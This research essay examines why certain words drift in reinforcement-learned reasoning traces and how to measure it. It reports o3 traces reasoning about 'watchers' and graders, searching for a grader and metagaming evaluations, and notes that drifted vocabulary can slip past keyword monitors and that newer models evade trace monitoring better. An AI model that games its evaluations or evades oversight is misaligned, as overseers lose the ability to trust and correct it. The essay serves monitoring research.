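# Predicting which words drift in reinforcement-learned reasoning traces

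## Which words changed in reasoning traces, and what a prediction must explain

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it answers. Researchers call this working a reasoning trace or a chain of thought. Developers train these models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, and each round of training makes high-scoring attempts more likely to recur. OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, is a well-known example. Its system card describes a family of models that learn this way to produce a long internal chain of thought before they answer.

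As training goes on, the reasoning traces of some of these models begin to use certain words far more often than ordinary prose does, or with new meanings. Either change counts as drift. The words are mostly ordinary English, and in o3's case they include "disclaim", "overshadow", "illusions", "vantage", "marinade", "parted" and "watchers". The question is whether anyone could have predicted these words before training began.

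### The vocabulary of o3

The fragments in the table come from two posts. *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025), on the forum LessWrong, quotes traces that o3 wrote during safety tests. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (OpenAI, March 2026) prints traces from a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model from one moment in training) late in o3's reinforcement learning and before any safety training. The reading of "watchers" is 1a3orn's, and the others are guesses from context.

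| Word | Fragment of a trace | Likely reading | Near-synonyms | Quoted by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| watchers | "we also want to appear plausible to watchers" | people who may be looking at the trace | observers, monitors | 1a3orn |
| vantage | "They can inspect vantage of conversation" | a view or record of the conversation | view, perspective | OpenAI |
| parted | "using code to compute is parted of conversation" | "part" | portion, piece | OpenAI |
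| illusions | "The final reward of this conversation (makes illusions) may test" | unclear | delusions, mirages | OpenAI |
| disclaim | "But we also disclaim—they can't see internal reasoning" | perhaps "note" or "deny" | deny, renounce | 1a3orn |
| overshadow | "illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade" | none apparent | eclipse, outweigh | 1a3orn |
| marinade | the same fragment | none apparent | sauce, brine | 1a3orn |

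Most readers will understand "watchers" at first sight. "Parted" may be just a slip for "part", and readers can guess what "vantage" means. The other unusual words don't make sense. The trace containing "marinade" then repeats "overshadows", "illusion" and "disclaim" ten times or more. Another contains "they escalate—they vantage—they escalate—they disclaim", repeats the same words for a while, and breaks off with "Ok I'm going insane". The model then returns to fairly legible English and finishes the task.

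OpenAI also lists "scoreboard" and "aggregator", which came to refer to whatever does the scoring. The late checkpoint produced "Myself" where a person would write "I", as in "Myself want to pass".

The near-synonyms in the table make the question hard. Neither OpenAI nor 1a3orn singles out "observers" or "eclipse" as an oddity of o3's traces, though either word would have served roughly as well as the one o3 used. A model under test often reasons about who might be checking its work, so subject matter explains why it needs a word for the checkers, but not why that word should be "watchers".

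Kenku, a commenter on 1a3orn's post, suggested that "watchers" is religious language, the kind used for supernatural beings who read minds and police morals. Another commenter, Raphael Roche, found this too sophisticated and thought the word's plain meaning was enough. Kenku's idea is at least an attempt to distinguish "watchers" from "monitors", which the plain meaning doesn't do, but neither commenter offered a test.

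### How one score moves every token

A language model works in tokens, which are whole words, parts of words or symbols. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. A program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and the step repeats. After the words "The developer's instruction", a model might give "overrides" a probability of 0.3, "outranks" 0.05 and "overshadows" 0.001. (These numbers are invented, and they treat each word as a single token.)

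The base model is the model before the reinforcement learning under study. A token's base probability is the probability that the base model gives it in a particular context, not how common the word is in books or on web pages. For example, "marinade" is rare in general English but quite likely after "leave the chicken in the".

Reinforcement learning then adjusts these probabilities. In mathematics and programming, a program can compute the reward by comparing the final answer with the known one or running the code against tests. It returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In its simplest form, RLVR grades only the final answer, not the trace.

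So a single number has to serve for a trace of perhaps several thousand tokens. The probability of the whole trace is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

log P(trace) = log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_T

A basic training step changes the model's parameters in the direction

A × (∇ log p₁ + ∇ log p₂ + … + ∇ log p_T)

where ∇ log p₁ is the adjustment that would make the first token likelier, and so on down the trace. A is the advantage, meaning how much better this attempt scored than the average attempt at the same question. It stands outside the bracket. The token that carried the crucial deduction and the token that did nothing at all get the same multiplier. 1a3orn puts the consequence in words: when an attempt succeeds, training makes everything in it slightly more likely.

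Training can move a model towards one of two synonyms even when the choice between them has no effect on the answer. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem and two succeed. The average score is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of +0.75 and each failure −0.25. All eight traces reach the same point, where the next word could equally well be "watchers" or "observers", and four take each. If each word appears in one success and three failures, its advantages sum to 0.75 − 3 × 0.25 = 0. But if both successes happen to contain "watchers", the advantages for that word sum to 2 × 0.75 − 2 × 0.25 = +1, while those for "observers", with four failures, sum to −1, so training moves the model towards "watchers".

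Over a very large number of attempts, luck of this kind should average out. But a real run has a finite number, and each round starts from the probabilities the last one left. Unless the developer adds a penalty for moving away from the base model, nothing in the reward pushes the probability of "watchers" back to its starting value. Real algorithms also rescale the advantage and limit the size of each step, which changes the size of the updates, but all the words in a trace still share a multiplier.

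Some evidence suggests that whole stretches of nonsense can spread like this. In a comment under 1a3orn's post, Bronson Schoen quoted a Meta report on its code-writing model CWM. According to the report, gibberish usually lowered the reward and so declined early in training, but it could increase again later, after training had reinforced some successful attempts that contained it.

A word may also spread because it helps. If traces with "watchers" reached the right answer more often than traces with "observers", the same arithmetic would make "watchers" more common each round. Counting the words in the finished model's traces cannot show which explanation is right.

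### More use and new meaning

"Marinade" is the clearest case of a rise in use. 1a3orn, repeating counts from an earlier study of o3, reports that the model uses the word 8,344 times as often as normal human text does when it works on science puzzles, and 6,943 times as often in tests of alignment (whether the model behaves as its developers intend). The ratios must be so large partly because people seldom write "marinade", but the rise is still enormous. In the fragments that 1a3orn quotes, the word has no new meaning that a reader could state.

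OpenAI found that, over training, "watchers" referred more and more often to overseers outside the test scenario, and that the word also became more frequent. A repurposed word is one whose meaning has changed in the traces, whether or not its frequency has changed too. "Redwood" looks like another repurposed word. Redwood Research is an AI safety organisation, but in the o3 traces that OpenAI studied, the name seems to stand for nearly anything to do with safety or evaluation, and it occurs more often than "OpenAI".

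This difference affects both detecting drift and predicting it. A table of word frequencies is enough to detect the drift in "marinade". OpenAI reports that "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" were difficult to identify and took extensive manual review, and it contrasts them with "disclaim", "illusions" and "overshadows", which sometimes appear in degenerate reasoning. The two kinds of drift may well have different causes. A property that predicts drift in "marinade" may not predict it in "scoreboard", so anyone making a forecast should specify which kind it covers.

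The term "language drift" is older than reasoning models. Around 2019 and 2020, researchers used it to describe a change in dialogue and translation agents that first learned a human language from examples and then trained on a reward for completing a task together. The agents kept completing the task, but their messages looked less and less like the language they had learned. Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, applies the term to unusual, non-standard and seemingly nonsensical language in chains of thought, and calls its causes "thus far poorly understood".

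### Who would use a forecast

People and programs that check traces for signs of trouble rely on words keeping their meaning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Mikulik, Korbak, Bengio et al., 2025) argues that systems that reason in human language offer a rare opportunity, because overseers can check their traces for an intent to misbehave. It also acknowledges that some misbehaviour goes undetected and that the opportunity may be fragile. Laboratories rely on this method. For example, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra lists monitoring of the model's full working record, including traces, among the precautions for internal use.

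A filter that searches traces for "grader" and "evaluation" would miss a trace about pleasing the "scoreboard". A monitor that is itself a language model might infer the meaning from context, but OpenAI's own researchers did not find these terms easily. If they had had a list of likely candidates before training, they could have tracked a few hundred words from the first checkpoint onward, when the new meanings were still rare and could be compared with the old ones.

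The laboratories' most recent statements on readability are not encouraging. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over the content of its trace and was less likely to put incriminating information there, although OpenAI saw no evidence of reasoning hidden inside innocent-looking text. In November *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026), a paper from OpenAI, examined how well a model reasons without a trace and how far it can control what the trace contains. The paper calls these imperfect proxies for monitorability, but still concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as they grow more intelligent. Later that month *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quoted OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra evades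 such monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests.

Omission and control are separate problems from vocabulary drift, but all three reduce the same safety margin. A trace can leave nothing out and still mislead a reader because its words have changed meaning. Koller offers a proof that constraining language drift also constrains the expected reward. If that holds for real training runs as well as for the mathematical model, developers who want the full reward will have to accept some drift, and knowing where to look for it becomes more useful.

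### Four properties that might pick out the words

Explaining why traces drift at all is easier than explaining why "vantage" in particular did. 1a3orn lists six possible causes, which can operate together. The odd words might form a more efficient language for the task, or be accidental leftovers from successful attempts. They might be filler that helps the model drop a stale line of thought, or a way to hide the reasoning from human readers. They might also come from unchecked random change, or from a conflict between habits the model learned separately. 1a3orn doubts the concealment explanation, partly because "marinade" is no more overused in the alignment tests, where a human is more likely to be reading, than in the science puzzles.

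Most of these causes don't determine which words change. Almost any word would serve as filler, and random change could affect any word that the model sometimes writes. Only the first cause helps much with prediction, since a more efficient language should favour words that are easy to produce or carry more meaning than is needed.

A prediction therefore needs a property of the word itself that is measurable before training starts. No published study appears to have tested the four obvious candidates against one another.

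- **Base probability.** Training can reinforce only what the model actually writes, so a word that the base model almost never produces should have little chance to spread, while one that it already produces nearly every time has little room to rise.
- **Tokenization.** A word that is a single token needs one draw to appear, whereas a word in three pieces needs three in a row, and this might give single-token words an advantage over their synonyms.
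- **Semantic flexibility.** A word with many senses, or one that fits many kinds of context, might slide into a new use more easily than a word with one narrow meaning.
- **Role as a discourse marker.** Words that link or manage stretches of text, such as "but", "so" and "wait", occur all through a trace and often at its turning points, so they come up for reinforcement constantly.

The list of words from o3 gives little support to the last of these, since "marinade" and "vantage" are not discourse markers. But the list is a poor sample, because it consists largely of words that struck a human reader as strange or that stood out against web text, where "marinade" is rare and "so" is common. If the frequency of "so" had doubled in o3's traces, few readers would have noticed, and nobody would have quoted it as an example.

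## Measuring drift: counting words and judging what they mean

Testing a prediction requires a fairer list than the one from o3, one that covers every word in the traces and shows how much the use of each has changed since the base model. Counting is mostly arithmetic, but words like "scoreboard" also require judgements about meaning. These judgements come from people, or from models used in their place, and differ more than one might expect.

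In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller formally define language drift as the expected Kullback-Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another) between human language and the model's output for the same prompts. This definition requires neither counting words nor judging what they mean. But as Sullivan and Koller acknowledge, nobody can compute the divergence in practice, because the true distribution of human language is unknown. Word counts are cruder, but they identify which words have drifted, which a single number for the whole model wouldn't do.

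### Counting at every checkpoint

A researcher gives the same prompts to the base model and to several checkpoints from the training run, with the same sampling settings and length limit. Each prompt needs several traces because a single sample can be unusual. A script then calculates each word's uses per million tokens. This rate adjusts for length, since traces often grow longer during training and a model that writes twice as much will use most words about twice as often per problem.

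It usually helps to count inflected forms such as "delve" and "delves" as one word. With o3, this could hide "parted", where the form itself is odd, so it is safer to keep both merged and separate counts.

Suppose a word occurs twice in a million tokens from the base model and 400 times in a million tokens from a late checkpoint. (These numbers are invented, as are those in the table below.) The plain ratio is 200. Many words never occur in the base sample at all, which would mean dividing by zero, so the usual fix is to add 0.5 to every count:

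(400 + 0.5) / (2 + 0.5) ≈ 160

The ratio is less precise than it looks. Even if the base model's true rate is exactly 2 per million, a sample of a million tokens will contain no uses about one time in seven, giving a smoothed ratio of 801. If the sample contains five uses, the ratio will be 73. With ten million tokens per checkpoint, or 2,000 traces of 5,000 tokens each, the ratio would usually fall between about 135 and 320. That range is still wide, and it assumes that uses are independent of each other.

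The researcher also needs to compare a word's rise with changes in similar words. Before looking at the later checkpoints, the researcher picks control words for each candidate word, with the same part of speech, the same number of tokens and about the same frequency in the base model's traces. If "watchers" rises 160-fold while its controls at most double or halve, the rise is specific to "watchers".

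Comparing a word with its near-synonyms is a stricter control. If a late checkpoint reasons about its overseers ten times as often as the base model did, that alone would make "watchers", "observers" and "monitors" each about ten times as frequent, and the share of "watchers" among them would stay the same. If that share rises, the change in subject matter can't easily explain it.

### Why rare words top the list

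Sorting words by their ratios produces a bad list. *Fightin' Words* (Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn, 2008) shows this by looking for the words that most distinguished Republicans from Democrats in US Senate speeches on abortion in 1999 and 2000. The odds of a Republican using a form of "baby" were 5.4 times those of a Democrat, which is informative, but the uninformative word "April" ranked higher, at 7.4.

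Adding 0.5 to each count did not help, because obscure words still filled both ends of the list. Requiring a minimum count doesn't help much either, because the list then fills with words that barely meet it. Subtracting one party's proportion from the other's caused the opposite problem, putting the common words "to" and "the" at the top of the list.

Their remedy keeps the ratio but divides it by its own uncertainty. Let y₀ be the word's count in the base sample and y₁ its count in the later one, and let n₀ and n₁ be the sizes of the two samples in tokens. The researcher adds α imaginary uses of the word to each sample, as part of a total of α₀ imaginary tokens. These additions are the prior. Then:

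δ = log[(y₁ + α) / (n₁ + α₀ − y₁ − α)] − log[(y₀ + α) / (n₀ + α₀ − y₀ − α)]

variance of δ ≈ 1/(y₁ + α) + 1/(y₀ + α)

z = δ / √variance

The first line is the change in the word's log-odds, which for a rare word is almost exactly the logarithm of the smoothed ratio. In the example above, with α = 0.5, δ is log 160, or 5.08. The variance is 1/400.5 + 1/2.5 = 0.40, nearly all of it from the two uses in the base sample, and z is 8.0.

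The value of α can vary by word. Monroe and colleagues preferred to make it proportional to how common the word is in some background text, so that a common word has to change more to score highly. When they used Senate speeches on all topics as the background, "the", "you", "not", "of" and "be" dropped out of the Republican top twenty, and words such as "infant" and "brutal" came in. For reasoning traces, the background could be the base model's traces on a different set of problems.

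| Uses per million, before → after | Smoothed ratio | z with α = 0.5 | z with a background prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 → 3 | 7 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 2 → 400 | 160 | 8.0 | 9.2 |
| 5,000 → 10,000 | 2 | 40 | 29 |

(Each sample is a million tokens. The background prior is worth another million, in which the three words occur 1, 2 and 7,500 times.)

The ratio ranks the word with three uses above the common word that doubled, though three uses could easily be luck. The z-score corrects that, but it is a poor measure of how far a word drifted. The common word's z of 40 means there is far more evidence that it drifted at all than there is for the word that went from 2 to 400, not that it drifted five times as far.

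For a forecast, it seems best to use z to decide which words have changed and δ to rank them. The cut-off for z should be strict because, in a vocabulary of 50,000 words, about 2,500 would pass the usual threshold of 1.96 by chance, while about three would pass a threshold of 4.

### The precedent of "nuanced" and "delve"

Comparing a model with its earlier self has a good precedent in research on chatbots. Most chatbots are trained on human feedback, in which people choose between two answers and the model learns to write the preferred kind. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, investigated whether this training explains why chatbots overuse certain words. They compared two versions of a small Llama model from Meta, one from before the training (Base) and one from after it (Instruct).

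Both versions received the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020, before chatbots were in common use, and wrote the rest. Base produced 2.3 million words and Instruct 2.2 million. Software tagged each word with its part of speech, and a chi-square test picked out the words whose frequency differed by more than chance. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 uses per million words in Base to 51.4 in Instruct, and the verb "underscore" from 4.3 to 124.9. Of 32 words that earlier researchers had named as typical of chatbots, 28 were on the resulting list.

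Instruct used 814 words significantly more than Base, and 813 of those more than the human authors had in the real second halves, so the choice of baseline hardly mattered. It may matter more for reasoning traces. A base model solving a math problem presumably writes "therefore" and "suppose" far more often than the average web page, so a comparison with web text would flag both words even if training had not changed how often the model uses them.

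The two Llama models differ in more than human feedback, so Juzek and Ward also tested directly whether people prefer the listed words. They showed people pairs of abstracts of about equal length, one of which used many of these words. In 4,039 ratings, people chose that version 52.4% of the time. This preference is small, but training could amplify it.

However, in pairs where the heavy version contained "nuanced", the word with the steepest rise, people chose that version only 46.6% of the time. Juzek and Ward suggest that raters may have noticed the word and disliked it. Rater preference doesn't apply as a cause of drift in the simplest RLVR, where nobody rates the trace, but the counting procedure can still be used there.

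To apply Juzek and Ward's method to o3's traces, one step would need to change, which is the use of another model to clean the texts first. They did this partly to remove passages where the model that wrote them had got stuck repeating itself, and in o3's traces that would delete much of the evidence.

### When many uses are really one

"Radar" is also near the top of Juzek and Ward's list, with a rise of 2,590%. They found that several of the abstracts were about radar, and that Instruct had picked up the word from them while Base had not. They attribute the rise to the modest sample size. At least a dozen other words on the list, including "theanine" (a compound found in tea), have the same base rate as "radar", 0.6 per million, or one or two uses in a sample of that size.

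The z-score doesn't remove "radar", which has a z of about 4 from roughly 36 uses against one or two. That would be strong evidence if each use were a separate choice, but a text that mentions radar once will probably mention it again.

In an earlier study, *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) removed topical words by hand. They listed words that had become more common in medical abstracts between 2020 and 2024, and each of them separately struck out words with an obvious explanation, such as "omicron". They kept any word they disagreed on.

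The extreme case in reasoning traces is "marinade". It occurs 114 times in one set of o3 traces, from a test of whether the model would underperform on purpose, and 100 of those uses are in the phrase "they parted disclaim marinade". A table of word frequencies would show "parted", "disclaim" and "marinade" as three rising words with at least 100 uses each, although only one phrase spread. A forecast scored word by word would therefore get three hits for naming all three words, or three misses for naming none.

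Two changes to the counting deal with most of this. The simpler one is to count the traces that contain a word, so that a loop of fifty repeats counts once. The other is to resample whole prompts, with all their traces, and recompute δ perhaps a thousand times. If a word's rise depends on two or three prompts, δ will vary widely between resamples. A search for repeated phrases of three or more words should come before either change, because a stock phrase can appear in many different traces.

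### Nonsense from a faulty server

Sometimes the strange words don't come from training. Jozdien (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, evaluated 14 models and reported that many of them often wrote traces that were hard or impossible to read. One was R1, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Jozdien ran R1 through an outside company that hosts open models.

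nostalgebraist (2026), in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, suspected the host. He reran the same code on the same science questions, with the same model, GPT-4o, grading legibility, and changed only the company serving R1. The average illegibility score fell from 4.30 to about 2.3. In the original paper 29.4% of traces had scored above 7, and in the rerun none scored above 5.

The second host also gave fewer wrong answers. The share fell from 40.3% to 28.8% overall, and from 78% to 48% on the questions where the original traces had been least readable. This suggests that the second host was not running a different or weaker version of R1, a possibility the previous result alone left open. Jozdien accepted that faulty setups had contaminated his R1 results. He still thinks some of the paper's other findings are interesting, including evidence that models get some use out of text that people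 can't read. Sullivan and Koller, writing in October 2026, cite the paper's findings without mentioning the problem.

nostalgebraist calls the faulty output "token soup", a mixture of unrelated words and fragments that could almost be random draws from the vocabulary. o3's traces instead repeat the same few words. In a word count, token soup should therefore appear as small increases in thousands of rare words, which a ranking by raw ratio would place near the top. It can also appear in the final answers. Anyone who measures drift should record which server and settings produced each trace, check that the model's test scores match its published ones, and repeat a sample of the prompts on a second server.

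### Judging what a word means

Some drift does not show up in word counts. Sullivan and Koller give an example from a small model trained by RLVR on school mathematics problems. In a question about grooming a dog, the model's trace confuses the cost of the dog, which isn't in the question, with the cost of the grooming. "Cost" and "dog" are both expected words there, so only a reader who follows the meaning will notice the confusion.

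To measure meaning, a researcher draws a random sample of a word's uses from each checkpoint, each with a few sentences of context. Labellers assign each use to one of a short list of senses or mark it "unclear". They shouldn't know which checkpoint a use came from, since that could lead them to find the trend they expect. Shuffling the uses from all checkpoints together before labelling helps prevent this.

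At least two people should label the same uses, so that the researcher can see how far they agree. *The BD-LSC Dataset* (2026), which deals with slang and standard senses of words, provides a workable pattern. Two annotators rated 200 example sentences for each sense on a five-point scale. The researchers then collapsed the ratings to acceptable or not and calculated Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

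κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Correcting for chance agreement matters most early in training, when a new sense is still rare. Suppose two people label 200 uses of "watchers" and each marks 20 as referring to someone outside the test. If they chose those 20 at random, they would agree on about 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82% of the uses. If they actually agree on 88%, κ is only (0.88 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.33, and just 8 of the 20 uses each person marked were also marked by the other.

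Real agreement figures can be about that low. For *Beyond frequency measures* (2026), a study of how terms change meaning in scientific papers, three people labelled 189 keywords. On average, pairs of them gave the same label 55.7% of the time (kappa 0.311). Language models agreed with the people about as well as the people agreed with one another, but the study still concludes that model labels are too unstable to replace human ones. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) notes that annotators have disagreed over fine distinctions between word senses for decades, and describes a compromise in which models flag the doubtful labels and experts settle them.

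Coarse categories should help. Deciding whether "watchers" means people inside or outside the test is probably easier than choosing among five dictionary senses.

The last step is to plot the share of each sense by checkpoint and combine it with the word's count. Suppose, again with invented figures, that "watchers" goes from 2 uses per million to 400, and the share referring to outside overseers goes from 10% to 80%. The new sense has then risen from 0.2 uses per million to 320, a factor of 1,600, while the old one has risen from 1.8 to 80, a factor of 44. If "scoreboard" stayed at 50 per million while the share of its uses with the outside sense went from 5% to 90%, the count alone would not show the change in meaning.

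### OpenAI's study of four words

OpenAI researchers followed much of this procedure in their March 2026 study of the words "reward", "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator". They were studying metagaming, their term for reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the story of a test. They ran checkpoints of o3 from before its safety training through five test scenarios. In one, the model has to record values that exceed a limit and can falsify the log. In another, it gets an impossible programming task and can claim to have done it. The others are a survey about seeking power, a quiz on which a high score has unwelcome consequences for the model, and a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

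For each checkpoint, they measured how often each of the four words referred to something outside the scenario. For example, "scoreboard" counted if it meant something that would score the model's own transcript, but not if it belonged to a game inside the test. The model rarely used these words early in training. Later it used them more, and a larger share of the uses referred to something outside the scenario.

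Longer traces don't seem to explain the increase in metagaming, because in the log scenario the proportion of samples containing it rose steadily while the amount of reasoning per sample stayed roughly level. The model's actions also support the interpretation of its words, since it sometimes searched the test environment for a "grader" that it assumed was there. Few studies of word meaning have this kind of behavioural check, and it partly makes up for the lack of a published figure for labeller agreement.

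The choice of scenarios is a weaker point. OpenAI says it first picked these five for technical reasons and has no principled reason to pool them, though it finds them fairly diverse. Other prompts could have given quite different results. Over the same training, the share of samples in which o3 said it was in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6% on alignment tests but stayed at zero on capability tests. Metagaming in the broader sense rose on both. In the quiz, talk of being evaluated increased when a high score would block the model's release, but not when a low score would.

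The stage of training also matters. Between the late checkpoint and the released o3, metagaming fell from 54.9% of samples to 2.7% in the log scenario but rose from 23.5% to 54.5% in the quiz. These figures are shares of samples, not word counts, but comparing word counts from only the base model and the finished model could easily mislead in the same way. The checkpoints should come from one continuous stretch of training.

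The biggest limitation for prediction is how the four words were selected. OpenAI found words like "disclaim" by comparing word frequencies in the traces with those in general web text and looking for extreme outliers. Other words, such as "watchers", needed manual review, probably because they are ordinary enough that a modest rise doesn't stand out. Both methods picked out words because they had changed. OpenAI gives no list of words that its reviewers examined and found unchanged, so nobody can say whether the drifting words differ from the rest in base probability, tokenization or anything else.

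Building that list is laborious but feasible. Labelling 200 uses of each of 500 words at five checkpoints would take 500,000 judgements. Labelling 50 uses of each word at only the first and last checkpoints would reduce that to 50,000, which a model could make while people checked a sample. Only the words whose senses had changed would then need labels at the three checkpoints in between.

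## Comparing the trained model with its base model, token by token

A change in how often the trained model writes "watchers" can come from a changed preference for the word or from changes in the text before it. Word counts can't fully separate the two, even when compared with counts of near-synonyms. A more direct approach is to give both models the same text and compare the probability each assigns to each word, given the words before it.

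The researcher feeds a trace that the trained model has already written to both models, without having either generate new text. At every position, each model computes its probabilities for the next token from the same preceding text, and the researcher compares the two sets of probabilities. The method needs probabilities from both models, and OpenAI hasn't released o3 or its base model for others to run, so outsiders can't apply it to "marinade". The published results come from open models, mostly Alibaba's Qwen family.

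Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) used this method earlier, in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, to study what changes when a developer turns a base model into a chatbot. They had Llama-2-chat answer 1,000 queries, always writing its most probable token, and then checked how the base model ranked each token. On average, the base model ranked 77.7% of the tokens first and 92.2% in its top three. The rest were mostly stylistic, such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry". Given the polite opening of one answer about a dog breed, the base model would also have written "Chihuahua" and the animal's weight and length.

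### One position in full

Suppose a trace has reached the words "The answer should look right to". The base model gives "observers" a probability of 0.6, "monitors" 0.3 and "watchers" 0.1. After training, the probabilities are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7. (The numbers are invented, and each word is a single token.)

The simplest measure is the rank shift, the difference between a token's rank in the two models. "Watchers" has moved from third place to first, a shift of two. Ranks are easy to explain but don't show how much the probabilities changed. If the three words had started at 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, a tiny change could have produced the same shift.

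The log ratio keeps the size and also the direction:

log(trained probability / base probability)

For "watchers" this is log(0.7 / 0.1) = 1.95. For the other two words it is log(1/3) = −1.10. Averaging the log ratios, with each word weighted by how often the trained model would write it, gives the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of the trained model from the base:

0.2 × (−1.10) + 0.1 × (−1.10) + 0.7 × 1.95 ≈ 1.03

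The unit is the nat because the logarithms are natural. KL divergence depends on which model comes first (swapping them here gives 0.79), and it becomes infinite if the trained model can produce a token to which the base model gives a probability of exactly zero.

Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids both problems by comparing each model with the midpoint between them. The midpoint here is (0.4, 0.2, 0.4), and the two comparisons are

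base: 0.6 log(0.6/0.4) + 0.3 log(0.3/0.2) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.4) = 0.226

trained: 0.2 log(0.2/0.4) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.2) + 0.7 log(0.7/0.4) = 0.184

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is their average, 0.205 nats. It ranges from 0, when the models agree completely, to log 2, or 0.693, when they have no token in common. *Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) classifies any position above 0.1 as high-divergence, so this one qualifies.

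Meng and colleagues' own software would have given this example a much higher score. On competition problems, they let the models draw only from the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.7, and they computed the divergence after that cut. In the example, the base model keeps "observers" and "monitors" while the trained model keeps only "watchers", so the sets don't overlap and the divergence rises to its maximum of 0.693. The cut can also hide a change. If a token's probability falls from 0.9 to 0.75, both models keep only that token and the score is zero. Meng and colleagues found the same overall pattern when they repeated the analysis without the cut, but the cut could matter a good deal for a single word.

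Even without the cut, Jensen-Shannon divergence can miss changes in rare words. Suppose "watchers" rises from 0.001 to 0.1 at some position, while "observers" falls from 0.999 to 0.9. The hundredfold increase in "watchers" gives a large log ratio of 4.6, but the divergence is only 0.033. A divergence threshold of 0.1 finds places where the likely next word has changed, but it will miss many places where an unlikely word has become much more likely, which is how one would expect a drifting word to start.

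### Most positions barely change

Meng and colleagues, most of them on Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compared Qwen2.5-32B, a base model with 32 billion parameters, with two versions of it trained by RLVR. One, SimpleRL, was trained with the standard method, GRPO, which computes the advantage much as in the earlier example with eight attempts. The other was trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that has no penalty for moving away from the base model and lets a token's probability rise further in each round of training before the update stops pushing it up. Each model wrote 32 answers to every problem in the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition.

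Divergence was near zero at more than 83% of positions under DAPO and over 98% under SimpleRL. The same broad pattern appeared in a smaller Qwen model, in a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, and on science questions instead of mathematics.

The looser limits seem to explain part of the gap between the two methods. Meng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with DAPO twice. One run stopped reinforcing a token after its probability had risen 28%, and the other stopped after 20%. With the 20% limit, fewer positions changed, but the most-changed positions changed more. Comparing drift across two models therefore requires knowing settings like this one, which companies seldom publish.

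On average, the trained model diverged most from its base model at the start of an answer, less through the middle and slightly more again at the end. Meng and colleagues link the divergence at the start to early decisions about how to approach the problem, and the rise at the end to formatting the answer and stopping. Individual traces were much less regular, with high-divergence positions scattered throughout. Still, a word that tends to occur in opening sentences will score higher than one from the middle of a trace largely because of where it occurs, so a fair comparison should match words by position.

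The study also tracked how the changes built up by running earlier checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter model over traces from the final one. Divergence rose throughout training, and the gap between the most-changed positions and the rest widened. The set of high-divergence positions grew more similar to the final set, slowly at first and then quickly near the end. Some of that late convergence is automatic, since the last checkpoint must match itself. But the slow start suggests that predicting the final vocabulary from an early checkpoint will be difficult.

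The figures may not carry over to a model like o3. These models trained mainly on mathematics, and nothing in the paper suggests that their traces came to resemble o3's. The runs may also have been short by the standards of a large company. An 8-billion-parameter model that trained for nearly twice as many steps as the 7-billion one still changed at few positions, which is some evidence that longer training makes little difference. But in a separate run with a 32-billion-parameter model, accuracy stalled for about a hundred steps and then climbed again, and reaching step 500 took more than 140,000 GPU hours. Meng and colleagues give no token comparison for that run.

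Sparsity also depends on the RLVR method. *Rebellious Student* (2026) applies the same 0.1 threshold to 30 hard problems, which the base model solved at most twice in eight attempts. The model trained with GRPO again stayed close to its base at most positions. A model trained with a new method, which reverses the signal from a teacher model to encourage exploration, diverged at far more positions.

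### The contrast with imitation

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example texts token by token instead of learning from a score. Meng and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B in this way on 42,000 examples from traces by DeepSeek's R1. The resulting model differed from its base at many more positions than the DAPO model did, and divergence was high throughout its answers. In a separate comparison with the same amount of data and number of steps, fine-tuning also changed the models' weights two to seven times as much as reinforcement learning.

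The models in the comparison of positions differ in both training method and source of text, because the fine-tuned model copied another model while the DAPO model learned from its own attempts. Huan, Li and colleagues at least used the same mathematics questions for both methods in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025). They trained one copy of Qwen3-14B-Base by reinforcement learning and others on solutions by a larger Qwen model. On a standard mathematics test, the KL divergence from the base model was 0.084 after reinforcement learning and 0.372 for one of the imitating models. The average rank shifts were 0.98 and 10.6, respectively.

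They also show which tokens changed rank in a single puzzle about the weights of "treeks", "squigs" and "goolees". In the reinforcement-learned model's answer, 15 tokens had a different rank in the base model, among them "define", "second", "add" and three uses of "Now". The imitating model's answer had 390 such tokens, including "Wait", "Alternatively" and "Hmm". These are raw counts, and a longer answer has more tokens that could shift, so the contrast is probably less extreme than it looks.

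Others have found the same contrast. *SRFT* (2025) reports that most token probabilities barely change under reinforcement learning but change much more under fine-tuning. *The Imitation Game* (2026), which uses Lin and colleagues' ranks, reports that fine-tuning redistributes probability much more broadly than reinforcement learning does, and that many of the shifts from fine-tuning concern what to say and how to present it.

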